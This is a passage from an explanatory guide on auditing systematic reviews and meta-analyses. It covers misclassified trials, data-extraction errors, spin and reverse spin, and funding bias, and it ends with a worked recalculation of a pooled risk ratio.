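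Ford's team repeated each of the eight reviews under that review's own rules. They checked whether the reviewers had followed their eligibility criteria, not whether the criteria were good. They sorted the trials into those the reviewers had rightly included, wrongly included or missed, extracted the data again from all the eligible trials, and recalculated the pooled effects.

In five of the eight reviews, 13% to 29% of the included trials were ineligible, and those trials supplied 8% to 26% of the patients. Six reviews together missed 17 different eligible trials, but the missing trials held only 3% to 11% of the eligible patients. An auditor who checked only for missing trials would probably have overlooked the larger problem of ineligible trials being included.

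All eight reviews also contained mistakes in the numbers copied from the trial reports. The share of eligible trials affected ran from 29% in the best review to 100% in the worst. (How common such mistakes are across medicine is a separate question.)

The eight reviews reported 16 pooled effects, of which 15 were wrong. Five differed from the recalculated effect by at least 10%. Another four differed by less than 10%, but recalculating them changed whether they were statistically significant. The errors in the other six had little consequence.

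Nine consequential errors out of 16 is a bad record, although "consequential" overstates some of them. A 10% difference would change a risk ratio of 0.80 to 0.72 or 0.88, which might not alter anyone's treatment. A small change can also make a barely significant result non-significant, and a reader who looked at the confidence intervals instead of whether the result was significant might see little difference.

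Ford and colleagues corrected the ineligible trials, the missing trials and the copying mistakes together, so their totals do not show how much each kind of error affected the results. An auditor can separate these effects by recalculating the estimate after each correction. Eight reviews of one illness, all from 2008 or earlier, are also weak evidence about reviews today.

### A correction at the BMJ

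Reviewers can mislabel a study in a published table without using that label in the analysis, as happened in *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026). The review examined how well researchers can reproduce the results of randomised trials using health records and other existing data. In a target trial emulation, researchers choose patients, treatments and follow-up from such data to imitate a trial as closely as they can. The review matched each emulation with the trial it imitated.

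The main measure was the ratio of ratios. If patients on a new drug died at 0.80 times the rate of the comparison group in the trial and 0.76 times in the emulation, the ratio of ratios is 0.76/0.80, or 0.95. A value of 1 means perfect agreement. The average can be 1 even when individual results disagree, because emulations that come out too high can cancel those that come out too low, so the team also calculated the correlation between the two sets of results.

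Before pooling, they converted ratios for good outcomes, such as survival, into ratios for bad ones, such as death, which prevents the most common kind of sign error. They also sorted the pairs by whether the emulation was "close". A close emulation needed at least moderate ratings for its comparison treatment and its outcome measure, with at least one rated good. It also could not have any of four specific problems, such as treatment that began in hospital or took a long time to work.

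The BMJ published the review in May 2026 and a correction notice in July. The researchers had noticed that a supplementary table and a table in the article gave different numbers of close emulations. They checked the source data and found that the classification in the supplementary table was wrong. The dataset they had analysed contained the correct classification, so the error misinformed readers but did not affect the results.

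The same check turned up mistakes that did affect the results. Some confidence intervals were wrong, and some of the effect estimates belonged to a different endpoint from the one intended. The authors also removed one pair, for a trial called RESONATE-2, because the comparison had relied partly on data from a randomised trial. They then ran the analyses again. Comparing the original abstract with the corrected one gives the following changes:

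| Result | Original | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the review | 107 | 106 |
| Pooled ratio of ratios | 0.96 (0.92 to 1.01) | 0.97 (0.92 to 1.03) |
| Correlation, all pairs | 0.59 (0.45 to 0.70) | 0.58 (0.43 to 0.69) |
| Pairs that differ by no more than chance would explain | 85 (79%) | 84 (79%) |
| Close emulations | 63 | 62 |
| Correlation, close emulations | 0.83 (0.73 to 0.89) | 0.83 (0.73 to 0.89) |
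| Close emulations that differ by no more than chance would explain | 55 (87%) | 54 (87%) |

RESONATE-2 appears to have been a close emulation that agreed with its trial, since each of those counts fell by one. If the borrowed data came from the same trial, some of that agreement was due to the shared data. But one pair in 107 has little effect on the overall results, and the authors are right that they can keep their main conclusion that emulations agree moderately well with trials, and better when they copy the design closely.

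The correction did change a secondary finding. The original abstract listed treatment that started in hospital as one of three features associated with poor agreement. The corrected abstract lists delayed treatment effects instead, and describes the analysis as exploratory. Someone planning an emulation might have worried about the wrong feature for two months, though the paper's combined model included both features before and after the correction.

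Even the new finding is weak. The P value for delayed effects is 0.03 on its own, but 0.052 after one adjustment for the number of features tested and 0.72 after a stricter one. The combined model explains only about 10% of the variation in agreement.

The notice is a good model for other authors. It gives the old and new values for the main results, identifies the excluded pair, and says that the original PDF remains available, so anyone can repeat the comparison.

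### Telling an error from a defensible judgement

An auditor who would have classified a study differently has not necessarily found an error. The auditor first checks the study against the review's own criterion, as stated in the protocol or methods section. A study that plainly breaks that criterion is a misclassified inclusion, even if there were good reasons to include it. An auditor who objects to a study that plainly meets the criterion disagrees with the criterion itself.

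An auditor can check a study's placement only if the reviewers wrote down their rule. Woodman and colleagues compared eight reviews of community programmes to promote physical activity and found that 22 of the 28 studies appeared in only one review. They then tried to use each review's criteria to explain why studies were missing from it. They could explain every absence for the three reviews that met their standard for a systematic review. For two reviews with largely unclear criteria, they could not explain 12 absences in one and 7 in the other. Those absences may have been errors or reasonable choices, and nobody outside the review teams can tell which.

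Many criteria are clear enough for most studies and ambiguous for a few. In those cases the auditor can ask whether the reviewers applied the criterion alike to studies with opposite results. The steps are:

1. Name the feature on which the decision turned, such as a control group that did stretching exercises.
2. Find every other study with that feature, including those on the excluded list.
3. Record how the reviewers treated each one, before looking at its result.
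4. Add the results and see whether studies that favoured the treatment fared differently from those that did not.
5. Recalculate the pooled estimate with all of these studies in and with all of them out.

If the reviewers treated similar studies alike, their decision is defensible even if the auditor would have chosen differently. In the HPV dispute, for instance, excluding a phase IV trial would look arbitrary only if the reviewers had included other trials labeled phase IV. If they treated similar studies differently, they may have a good reason, but they should tell readers what it is.

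Uneven treatment can also arise by chance. Suppose that ten trials used stretching as the control, and the reviewers included five of the six that favoured exercise but only one of the four that did not. Choosing six of the ten trials at random would produce a split at least this favourable to exercise 12% of the time. The auditor can still report the inconsistency and should correct it, but has weak grounds for accusing anyone of choosing studies by their results.

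Wang and colleagues excluded RESONATE-2 because its emulation relied partly on trial data, yet they kept four other pairs in the main analysis whose emulations used datasets from randomised trials. The eligibility criteria call for observational studies, but the listed exclusions do not mention the use of trial data. Wang and colleagues may have had a sound distinction in mind. Treating the participants in one trial as an ordinary group of patients to imitate another trial is different from mixing trial data with routine records in a single comparison. The criteria do not state this distinction. In a published analysis without the four pairs, the ratio of ratios was still 0.97, so the possible inconsistency makes no difference to the pooled result.

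### The dispute over social media experiments

Decisions about coding matter more when a pooled effect is close to zero. In 2024 Chris Ferguson, a psychologist at Stetson University, published a meta-analysis of 27 experiments on social media and mental health. Its pooled effect was not statistically significant. Rausch and Jonathan Haidt argued in *The Fundamental Flaws of The Only Meta-Analysis of Social Media Reduction Experiments* that Ferguson had miscoded several of the studies. Haidt is a prominent advocate of the view that social media harms teenagers, so he had a stake in the answer. Ferguson's side comes from emails his critics quoted, which are a poor substitute for a published reply.

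In Ferguson's coding, a negative effect means that social media helped people or that giving it up harmed them. The largest negative effect in the meta-analysis, −0.365, came from an experiment by Lepp and Barkley. Forty participants each spent 30 minutes walking on a treadmill, studying, using social media and sitting idle in a quiet room. Their mood worsened when they used social media, but it worsened more when they sat idle. Ferguson compared social media with sitting, which Lepp and Barkley had labelled the control condition. Rausch and Haidt replied that sitting idle was itself an unpleasant task, and that social media had a worse effect on mood than walking or studying.

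Lepp thanked the critics' collaborator David Stein for describing the study accurately and urged Ferguson to answer Stein. Ferguson replied that he was "comfortable with my interpretation of your data". Ferguson's written criterion required a comparison of social media with a control condition, and he used the condition labelled "control". That was probably a poor choice, since the result depends on how boring the alternative was, but it met his criterion. An auditor should report it as a disputed judgement and show the estimate both ways.

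Ferguson entered 80 participants for this study, although the same 40 people took part in both conditions. He agreed that this was a mistake. Doubling the sample size can double a study's weight, so the study with the most favourable result for social media had far more influence than it should have.

The critics' other main complaints also differ a good deal in strength:

| Study | Ferguson's coding | Critics' objection | Assessment under his own rules |
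|---|---|---|---|
| Deters and Mehl | Included, −0.207 | Participants posted more often, but nobody measured time spent | Ineligible: the criteria require studies of time spent |
| Gajdics and Jagodics | Included, −0.364 | Pupils gave up their phones for a school day, not only social media | Probably ineligible, and he left out a similar phone study |
| Kleefield | 82 participants | 29 of them watched an educational video and belong to neither relevant group | Uneven: he left out irrelevant groups elsewhere |
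| Przybylski and colleagues | 600 participants | Only 297 finished and entered the analysis | Uneven: for most studies he counted those analysed |
| Brailovskaia and colleagues (2022) | Effect of 0 | The article reports benefits from cutting down | Uneven: he calculated an effect for another study without significant results |
| van Wezel and colleagues | Included | The control group cut its use by 49.7%, against 58.3% in the treatment group | Judgement: the study had a control group, although the comparison was weak |

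Ferguson defended the zero for the Brailovskaia study by saying that most of the differences between groups were not significant, and that he was interested in the results up to six months, by which time the averages were very close or overlapping. Preferring the six-month results could have been reasonable if he had written the rule down and used it throughout. But very close averages still differ, and the article contained the averages and standard deviations he needed to calculate the difference. For a dissertation by Ward, which also reported no significant results, he entered −0.298.

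The objection to including the van Wezel study is weaker than it looks. Both groups in the study cut their use by about half, so comparing them cannot show much about the effect of cutting down. A better protocol might have excluded such experiments, but Ferguson's did not. To remove the study now, the critics would have to add a rule after seeing the results and apply it to all 27 experiments, including those in which cutting down seemed to help.

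Rausch and Haidt say that the errors all push the estimate towards no effect. In a later part of the series on After Babel, Haidt's newsletter, Stein argued that the errors alone made the result non-significant. The three largest sample-size mistakes they found all involve studies with negative effects. This is some evidence of a one-sided pattern, but critics would also tend to find it if they looked hardest at the studies they disagreed with. To find out whether the errors lean one way, someone with no preference between the two sides would have to recode every study.

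In *Unjustifiable Methods and How I plan to fix this*, Matthew Jané (2024) agreed with Ferguson's critics that he had miscalculated effect sizes and pooled measures of different things. Jané decided to recalculate all the effects for depression and anxiety in a public meta-analysis that he could update and correct. In *A Response to Jonathan Haidt’s Response*, he also criticized the critics' own reanalysis. Rausch and Haidt had written that their results "clearly indicate" that experiments lasting several weeks improve some aspects of well-being, and Jané answered that the results "absolutely do not". Ferguson's coding errors are a good reason to distrust his pooled estimate, but they do not show that the true effect is the one his critics expected.

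## Conclusions that the review's own tables do not support

Reviewers can find every eligible study, code each one correctly and still write a conclusion that does not follow from the results. One team compared albumin, a blood protein, with salt solutions for seriously ill patients and concluded that "albumin is a safe treatment". In their pooled results, the risk of death with albumin was 1.11 times the risk with the alternative, with a confidence interval from 0.95 to 1.28. That interval is compatible with anything from a 5% lower risk of death to a 28% higher one, so the trials had not shown whether albumin was safe or dangerous.

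*A new classification of spin in systematic reviews and meta-analyses* (Yavchitz, Ravaud and colleagues, 2016) uses the albumin review as an example of spin. An auditor can find this kind of spin with only the abstract and the forest plot, but two careful readers can disagree about whether a sentence overstates a result.

### Thirty-nine types of spin

Yavchitz and colleagues defined spin as reporting, deliberate or not, that makes a treatment look more effective or safer than the results show. To list its forms, they searched earlier research on spin, Cochrane's guidance for reviewers, and letters and editorials about the interpretation of reviews. Two authors sorted the candidates by where they could occur, then all seven discussed and reworded each one and approved the final list. The list has 39 types, of which 28 can occur in the main text and 21 in the title or abstract. Thirteen are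 specific to systematic reviews, such as dwelling on one favourable trial instead of the pooled result.

The types fall into three groups. Misleading reporting means leaving out or obscuring something readers need. The abstract of one review did not mention that only 8 of its 36 trials contributed to the meta-analysis of the primary outcome. Misleading interpretation means drawing the wrong conclusion from reported results, as with albumin. Inappropriate extrapolation means applying the results to something the reviewers didn't study. In a review of biologic drugs for psoriasis, the authors pooled a whole class of drugs but drew a conclusion about one of them.

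Yavchitz and colleagues then asked members of Cochrane how likely each of the 21 abstract types was to distort a reader's interpretation. They invited 476 people and used the answers of 122. Each participant sorted cards, one for each type, into seven piles scored from −3 (less severe) to +3 (more severe). These are the nine types with the highest average scores. The examples are invented, except those about albumin and psoriasis.

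| Type of spin in the abstract | Average score | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends a treatment without support from the findings | 1.83 | "Doctors should prescribe exercise", after an inconclusive result |
| Claims an unsupported benefit in the title | 1.43 | "Exercise relieves depression", above a pooled effect near zero |
| Selects or overemphasises favourable outcomes | 0.75 | Reports better sleep but not the lack of effect on depression |
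| Claims safety from a non-significant result with a wide interval | 0.46 | Albumin |
| Claims a benefit despite a high risk of bias in the trials | 0.43 | "Exercise works", with no mention that the trials were poor |
| Selects or overemphasises reassuring results on harms | 0.31 | Reports that falls were rare but not that joint injuries were common |
| Extends the findings to a different treatment | 0.19 | Psoriasis |
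| Treats an indirect measure as overall improvement | 0.16 | Presents a drop in a stress hormone as recovery from depression |
| Claims a benefit despite reporting bias | −0.12 | Ignores signs that unfavourable trials went unpublished |

Only the top two types scored well above the rest. The ninth scored −0.12 and the tenth, hiding a conflict of interest, scored −0.16, so there is no clear gap after the ninth. The participants, who were experts guessing how other people would read, also disagreed a good deal and judged each type without knowing which drug or side effect was involved. The lowest-ranked type was stressing a relative effect when the absolute effect is small, such as saying that a drug halves a risk when it lowers the risk from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000.

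There is better evidence that spin in general affects readers. In a randomised trial that Yavchitz and colleagues cite, clinicians read abstracts of cancer trials whose primary outcome was not statistically significant. They were more likely to think the treatment worked when the abstract contained spin.

### Bias ratings that do not reach the conclusion

Reviewers can claim a benefit despite known biases if they forget their own ratings. Page and Higgins (2016), in *Rethinking the assessment of risk of bias due to selective reporting*, examined how Cochrane reviewers used one such rating, the risk that trial authors had reported results selectively. They obtained the ratings for 8,434 studies in 586 reviews from the first eight issues of 2015. Reviewers rated 1,055 of the studies (13%) at high risk. In 181 reviews, the reviewers suspected that at least one study's authors had withheld an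 outcome or reported it only in part.

Page and Higgins drew 100 of those 181 reviews at random and looked for any acknowledgement that a result was missing data. A sentence saying that two trials had measured pain but not reported it would have counted. In 21 reviews the risk-of-bias table did not name the missing outcome, so a reader could not tell which result to distrust. Reviewers acknowledged the missing data in the main text of 24 of the other 79 reviews (30%), in 11 of the 63 abstracts that covered an affected outcome (17%), and in 9 of the 47 summary-of-findings tables that covered one (19%). They were much more likely to do so in the main text when a primary outcome was affected (42%) than when only secondary outcomes were (7%).

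The figure for the main text may understate how often reviewers mentioned the missing data. Page, who did all the classifying himself, checked the section on the effects of treatment, so he would have missed a reviewer who raised the missing data only in the discussion. Some of the ratings were also mistaken. For 73 studies, the reviewers' stated reason had nothing to do with selective reporting, and a few reviewers gave a high-risk rating because, they wrote, the authors had reported every outcome. Ignoring a rating like that does no harm. But the figure for abstracts is low enough that readers should not assume the data are complete when an abstract doesn't mention missing data.

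Page and Higgins blamed much of this on Cochrane's rating form, which at the time gave each trial a single rating for selective reporting. Suppose a trial reported its depression result in full but left out a disappointing result for anxiety. The whole trial would be rated high-risk, although its depression result might be sound. The omission would damage the review's analysis of anxiety, because the trial could not be included there, but the form did not prompt reviewers to mention this in that analysis. The later ROB-ME tool addresses the problem by rating each pooled result for the risk of bias from missing results.

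### Meta-analyses with ties to a drug company

Forgetfulness would not explain a pattern that depends on who paid for the review. Yank, Rennie and Bero (2007), in *Financial ties and concordance between results and conclusions in meta-analyses*, looked for such a pattern in 124 meta-analyses of blood pressure drugs published through 2004. They coded a meta-analysis's results as favourable if they were statistically significant and favoured the drug under study, and its conclusions as favourable if its authors favoured the drug. Anything else, including a neutral verdict, counted as not favourable.

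Forty-nine of the meta-analyses had financial ties to a single drug company. The ties included funding, the authors' employment, publication in a sponsored journal supplement, and disclosures by the first author in the previous three years. In this group, 27 meta-analyses (55%) had favourable results, but 45 (92%) had favourable conclusions, so at least 18 had a favourable conclusion without a favourable result. Meta-analyses funded by non-profit bodies, alone or together with drug companies, had no such gap. Meta-analyses tied to one company were also no more likely than the others to have favourable results, which suggests that any distortion arose when the authors wrote their conclusions.

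The odds of a favourable conclusion were 4.09 times as high for meta-analyses with ties to one company as for those without (interval 1.30 to 12.83), and 5.11 times as high after adjustment for the quality of the meta-analysis. The difference is less dramatic in percentages. An odds ratio of 4.09 means that 55 of the 75 meta-analyses without such ties must have had favourable conclusions, which is 73%, compared with 92% of those with ties.

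*How valid were the assessments of concordance between results and conclusions*, an online letter in the BMJ, objects to how the team rated the papers. Yank, who did most of the coding, knew who had funded each paper, and the team expected to find that funding mattered. A second rater, who did not know the funding, coded 24 of the papers, chosen at random. The two raters' agreement was 0.74 for results but only 0.60 for conclusions, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

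The letter-writer then looked at a few of the papers whose conclusions were supposedly more favourable than their results. The second was about losartan, and its discussion section opened by describing the "comparable efficacy" of losartan and three rival drugs, which hardly favours losartan. The letter-writer's company writes manuscripts for pharmaceutical companies and so had an interest in discrediting the study, but anyone can check this claim against the losartan paper.

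Two errors like this would be enough to undermine the comparison between funders. If one of the 45 favourable ratings was wrong, the odds ratio falls from 4.09 to 3.20 and remains statistically significant. If two were wrong, it falls to 2.61, with an interval from 0.96 to 7.06, and is no longer significant. These figures assume no errors among the other 75 papers and leave out the adjustment for quality, which made the link stronger. The gap between results and conclusions within the company-linked group is much more robust, because closing it would take 18 wrong ratings. Some of those 18 conclusions may have been fair, though, because finding that a drug works as well as its rivals is arguably good news for the drug, even if no difference between them is significant. Epstein's (2007) accompanying editorial, *Influence of pharmaceutical funding on the conclusions of meta-analyses*, accepted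 that the ratings were subjective but called the key findings "likely to be robust". That seems right for the gap between results and conclusions, but too generous for the comparison between funders.

A smaller study did not find the same problem. In *Industry-supported meta-analyses compared with meta-analyses with non-profit or no support*, Jørgensen, Maric and colleagues (2008) had two people independently assess 39 meta-analyses from 2004 that compared one drug with another. They judged that the data supported the conclusions in 9 of the 10 meta-analyses with industry support and in 15 of the 18 with non-profit support or none. Four in each group recommended the new drug without reservation (40% against 22%), but with so few papers chance could easily produce that difference.

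The assessors found a much larger difference in the methods. On a seven-point quality scale, the typical score was 2.5 with industry support and 6 without. However, half of the 18 reviews without industry support were Cochrane reviews, and the assessors all worked at a Cochrane centre. When they left out the Cochrane reviews, the scores were 2 and 3. Still, two of the industry-supported meta-analyses included only studies that the sponsoring company supplied. An auditor who only compares such a review's tables with its conclusion will miss this selection, because the two can match perfectly.

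### Reverse spin

Reviewers can also make a treatment look worse than their results do. Yavchitz and colleagues left this out of their definition of spin, partly because earlier researchers had done so and partly to give their survey participants a single idea to judge. O'Leary, La Rosa and Polosa proposed a name for it in *Reverse spin bias* (2026), after reading systematic reviews of e-cigarettes for quitting smoking. They noticed that many reviewers reported a benefit but then declined to recommend e-cigarettes, or recommended against them.

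Of 16 reviews published from 2021 to 2025, 13 found e-cigarettes significantly more effective than other methods of quitting smoking, but only three review teams recommended them. These counts come from a summary by CoEHAR, the research centre behind the article. A quick search for reviews of medical cannabis for pain found a similar mismatch in 10 of 29. O'Leary and colleagues speculate that reviewers do this to improve their chances of publication or to support a position they already hold, but they have no direct evidence of motive.

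In the protocol for their larger project on these reviews, *e-Cigarette Use and the Cessation of Tobacco Cigarette Smoking* (2023), O'Leary and Polosa both declare an affiliation to the Center of Excellence for the Acceleration of Harm Reduction (CoEHAR). Harm reduction here means moving smokers to less dangerous sources of nicotine, so the centre's mission depends on products such as e-cigarettes. An article in the trade magazine Tobacco Reporter, *‘Reverse Spin Bias’ Impacting Vape Studies*, described the findings as reinforcing the vaping sector's concerns. None of this makes the counts wrong, but the authors also decided which reviews showed the bias.

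The main weakness of the argument is that a recommendation should depend not only on whether a treatment works but also on its harms, the certainty of the evidence, cost and the alternatives. Often it isn't the reviewers' job to make one. *Effectiveness of e-cigarettes as a stop smoking intervention in adults*, for example, reviews benefits and harms to inform a Canadian task force, which would then draw up the guideline. Reviewers who report a benefit and leave the recommendation to a panel have not contradicted themselves. Cochrane's experts also ranked unsupported recommendations as the most severe type of spin, and put claims of benefit based on badly biased trials fifth. A reviewer who takes that ranking seriously will sometimes report a significant benefit without making a recommendation.

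O'Leary and colleagues identified five ways in which reviewers dismissed their own findings. Whether each is a fault depends on what else is in the review:

| What the reviewers did | Defensible if | Reverse spin if |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted the evidence as a whole | Their certainty ratings were low | They called it weak without rating it |
| Discredited the individual studies | Their risk-of-bias ratings support the criticism | They criticised only the studies that favoured the treatment |
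| Appealed to fear | Their tables contain evidence of harm | They relied on harms that they had not examined |
| Rejected the type of treatment in advance | They stated the objection openly as a value judgement | They presented it as a finding |
| Omitted favourable findings | The findings came from unplanned or minor analyses | The findings concerned a main outcome |

The last row needs particular care because one of the omissions that Tobacco Reporter describes, leaving favourable subgroup results out of a conclusion, may be good practice. Yavchitz's list of forms of spin includes emphasising subgroups.

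Some of these objections can be tested. A reviewer who distrusts industry-funded e-cigarette trials can remove them and pool the rest. Cochrane's *Electronic cigarettes for smoking cessation* excluded trials funded by tobacco or vaping companies in this way and its conclusions did not change, so industry funding is a poor reason to dismiss its result.

It's hard to say how common reverse spin is. O'Leary's team noticed it in reviews of e-cigarettes and then looked at cannabis as another controversial treatment, so their figures may not apply to less disputed treatments. The 13 favourable reviews of e-cigarettes probably share many trials, so they are not 13 separate confirmations of a benefit. Drug Science, a British organisation that studies drug policy, points out that the article illustrates the bias and that it would take a wider study to find out how often it occurs.

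### Why estimates of spin range from half to nearly all

Researchers have used the Yavchitz list to measure ordinary spin in many fields, with very different results. *Assessment of “Spin” in the abstracts of systematic reviews* (Balogun, Jain and colleagues, 2026) covers reviews from three leading journals of shoulder, elbow and hand surgery. *Evaluation of Spin Bias in the Use of Platelet-Rich Plasma* (Im, Dajani and colleagues, 2026) covers reviews of a blood product that surgeons use to help torn knee cartilage heal. *Evaluating Spin Bias in the Abstracts of Systematic Reviews and Meta-Analyses* covers reviews of robot-assisted hip replacement.

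| Study | Reviews | Types of spin scored | Abstracts with at least one type | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balogun and colleagues, arm and hand surgery | 54 | 9 | 28 (52%) | 39% to 65% |
| Im and colleagues, knee cartilage | 16 | 15 | 15 (94%) | 72% to 99% |
| *Evaluating Spin Bias*, robotic hip surgery | 12 | 15 | 11 (92%) | 65% to 99% |

The intervals, calculated here from the counts, are wide because samples of 12 or 16 reviews are small. But chance is unlikely to account for the whole difference.

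Part of the difference comes from the length of the checklist. If each type of spin occurred independently in 10% of abstracts, 61% would contain at least one of nine types and 79% at least one of fifteen. In practice, types of spin tend to occur together, which makes the effect smaller. In the knee study, though, 18 of the 49 instances of spin belonged to the six extra types. Seven of those 18 were failures to report a wide confidence interval, which Balogun and colleagues would not have counted.

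The choice of reviews also affects the rate. Balogun and colleagues accepted only reviews whose abstracts reported a statistically significant difference, and they acknowledge that this may have raised their figure. Reviewers who find no difference have less to exaggerate. The rate also varies by topic. Among the earlier studies of shoulder and arm surgery that Balogun and colleagues cite, it ranges from about a third of reviews of rotator cuff tears to every review of one operation to rebuild the top of the shoulder joint.

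The largest source of variation is probably how raters treat abstracts that omit a caveat. In Balogun's study, 27 of the 28 abstracts with spin claimed a benefit despite reporting bias, and 22 claimed one despite a high risk of bias in the trials. If the raters had not counted these two types, at most 10 of the 54 abstracts (19%) would have contained any spin. No other type appeared in more than two abstracts. A 250-word abstract can easily leave out a caveat that appears in the full article. In the knee study, 14 of the 16 reviews were rated on AMSTAR 2, a checklist for appraising reviews, as having considered the risk of bias when interpreting their results. Yet five of the 16 abstracts claimed a benefit despite a high risk of bias, so at least three of those five came from reviews that discussed the problem in the full text.

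Whether a conclusion counts as spin can be a close call, as in the repository abstract of the exercise review. One rater might call its unqualified "is" spin because of the risk of bias in the trials, while another might accept it because the same abstract reports the low certainty rating.

Raters can apply the same rules consistently and still be too strict or too lenient. Balogun's two raters practised together on ten abstracts and then agreed well, with a score of 0.76. Two raters from another team who had a different idea of what an abstract must mention could agree just as well and arrive at a very different rate.

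People who study spin make this kind of mistake too. In the results section of their abstract, Balogun and colleagues report that reporting bias was the most commonly ignored problem, in 27 reviews, but in the abstract's conclusion they say it was a high risk of bias, for which the full article gives a count of 22. They also describe the nine types of spin as those believed to be the most common in the literature, but Yavchitz's participants had ranked them by how misleading they seemed, and nobody had yet counted how often they occurred.

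## How an audit is carried out, with a worked example

An auditor should decide which studies belong in a review before looking at their results. Someone who already knows that a trial found serious harm will struggle to judge impartially whether it met the eligibility criteria. The procedure below follows that order, starting with checks that require only the review itself.

1. Copy each claim from the title, abstract and plain-language summary word for word, and note beside it the table or forest plot that should support it.
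2. Compare the study counts in the flow diagram, the list of included studies, the forest plots and the abstract. Account by name for every study that is in one place but not another.
3. Test every study against the written criteria, both for the review and for each analysis, without looking at its results.
4. Extract the data again from the original reports, without looking at the review's values.
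5. Recompute the pooled estimate, first from the review's own figures and then from the corrected ones.
6. Compare the corrected result with the wording of the claim.
7. Sort the discrepancies by cause and by how much each one changes the result.
8. Send the findings to the review's authors, and consider their reply before publishing.

### Carrying out the steps

Listing the claims keeps the work manageable. A review may contain dozens of analyses, but an auditor checking the abstract only has to examine the few behind its claims. If no table supports a claim, the auditor has found a problem before reading any trial reports.

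Study counts can differ for good reasons, since some trials meet the criteria but have no usable numbers. The auditor should still identify each missing trial, and can use a study-by-outcome matrix to record why each one is missing.

When testing eligibility, the auditor has to check studies that look fine as well as studies on the excluded list. An auditor who examines only the trials that favour a treatment will find mistakes only among those trials. If a criterion is ambiguous, the auditor checks whether the reviewers applied it equally to similar studies.

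Extracting the data without seeing the review's values matters because people tend to find the number they are looking for. An auditor who sees 0.30 in the review and then finds 0.30 in the trial report may not notice that it belongs to the wrong time point. REPRISE, a research project on whether others can reproduce systematic reviews, uses a similar blinded design. Ideally, two people extract the data separately. Li and colleagues cite a study in which two independent extractors made fewer errors than one extractor whose work a second person checked. They also advise recording the exact words behind any judgement and where they appear, which makes later disagreements easier to settle.

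Some differences between the new values and the old ones will be legitimate, for instance because the reviewers converted a result to another scale. Cochrane reviewers must compare the size and direction of each effect with the original report. An auditor can do a rough version of this check by reading the trial authors' conclusion. If they concluded that the drug caused more nausea and the forest plot shows less, somebody has probably reversed a sign.

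The auditor first recomputes the estimate from the review's own figures, to separate mistakes in calculation from mistakes in data. If the published inputs don't reproduce the published result, the reviewers may have used a different method or made an error. *ROBIS* (Whiting, Savović and colleagues, 2016) mentions two errors to look for. One is treating a standard error as a standard deviation. In a group of 100 people, the standard error of the average is a tenth of the standard deviation, so this mistake makes a standardised mean difference ten times too large. The other is averaging risk ratios directly instead of their logarithms.

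The auditor should show the findings to the review's authors before publication, because they may know something the auditor doesn't. Shea, Reeves and colleagues (2017) point out in *AMSTAR 2* that an apparent flaw in a critical area may not be fatal once the review's authors supply more information. In the HPV dispute, a single email from the Cochrane reviewers could have explained the trial names that misled their critics.

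### What an auditor can expect to find

Few reviews give an auditor everything this procedure requires. In *Changing patterns in reporting and sharing of review data in systematic reviews*, Nguyen, Kanukula and colleagues (2022) examined a random sample of 300 reviews with meta-analyses from November 2020, looking at the first meta-analysis reported in each.

| What the auditor needs | Used for | Reviews that supplied it |
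|---|---|---|
| Protocol or registration record | Testing eligibility | 42% |
| A reference to at least one excluded article | Testing eligibility | 22% |
| Each study's summary statistics, such as averages or numbers of events | Checking extraction | 72% |
| How the reviewers converted or prepared the data | Checking extraction | 34% |
| Each study's effect and its precision | Recomputing | 96% |
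| Data files or analysis code | Recomputing | 7% |

An auditor can therefore recompute the estimate for almost every review, but will often find it difficult to test eligibility. The auditor may be unable to match the results of random-effects analyses exactly, because only 21% of the reviews that used one named the method for estimating the variance between trials. The sample predates the 2020 version of PRISMA, so reporting may have improved since. But 82% of the reviews cited a reporting guideline, and Nguyen and colleagues found no evidence that these reported more completely than the rest.

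The typical meta-analysis in the sample pooled only six studies, so the small number of trials in the following example is realistic.

### A worked example

Suppose a review examines whether a drug increases the risk of a particular harm and includes only randomised trials comparing the drug with a placebo. The abstract states "no increase in harm", with a risk ratio of 1.06 and a 95% confidence interval from 0.85 to 1.30. The risk ratio is the risk of harm in the drug group divided by the risk in the comparison group.

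Reviewers pool the natural logarithms of risk ratios because zero then means no difference in risk, and a doubling and a halving of the risk are equally far from zero. The table gives each trial's log risk ratio (y), its standard error (SE) and its weight (w = 1/SE²).

| Trial | y | SE | w | w × y | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.25 | 16 | 4.8 | 1.35 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.20 | 25 | 2.5 | 1.11 |
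| C | 0.40 | 0.50 | 4 | 1.6 | 1.49 |
| D | 0.20 | 0.25 | 16 | 3.2 | 1.22 |
| E | −0.30 | 0.20 | 25 | −7.5 | 0.74 |
| F | 0.50 | 0.25 | 16 | 8.0 | 1.65 |

The review's list of included studies has all six trials, but the forest plot shows only A to E. The reviewers give no reason for leaving out F, which reported the harm in full. The auditor then reads the methods of all six trials and finds that E compared the drug with another active drug rather than a placebo. Patients in E had a 26% lower risk of harm on the drug than on the other drug. If the other drug is itself harmful, the drug could still be more harmful than a placebo, so E's result does not answer the review's question.

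The correct analysis (trials A, B, C, D and F) and the published one both include five trials, so an auditor who compared only the number of trials in the abstract and the forest plot would have missed the error.

Fresh extraction confirms the values in the table. The auditor then repeats the published calculation with trials A to E:

- total weight: 16 + 25 + 4 + 16 + 25 = 86
- total of w × y: 4.8 + 2.5 + 1.6 + 3.2 − 7.5 = 4.6
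- pooled log risk ratio: 4.6/86 = 0.0535, which converts to a risk ratio of e^0.0535 = 1.05
- standard error: 1/√86 = 0.1078
- interval: 0.0535 ± 1.96 × 0.1078, or −0.158 to 0.265, which converts to 0.85 to 1.30

The result is 1.05 instead of the published 1.06, but the interval matches, so the difference is probably due to rounding. (Averaging the risk ratios themselves with the same weights would have given 1.08.) Recomputing from the published figures is the check that can be done on almost every review, but here it reveals neither of the serious errors.

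Removing E takes 25 from the total weight and −7.5 from the total of w × y. Adding F adds 16 and 8.0.

| Trials in the analysis | Σw | Σwy | Pooled log risk ratio | Risk ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published (A to E) | 86 | 4.6 | 0.053 | 1.05 | 0.85 to 1.30 |
| E removed | 61 | 12.1 | 0.198 | 1.22 | 0.95 to 1.57 |
| F added | 102 | 12.6 | 0.124 | 1.13 | 0.93 to 1.37 |
| E removed and F added | 77 | 20.1 | 0.261 | 1.30 | 1.04 to 1.62 |

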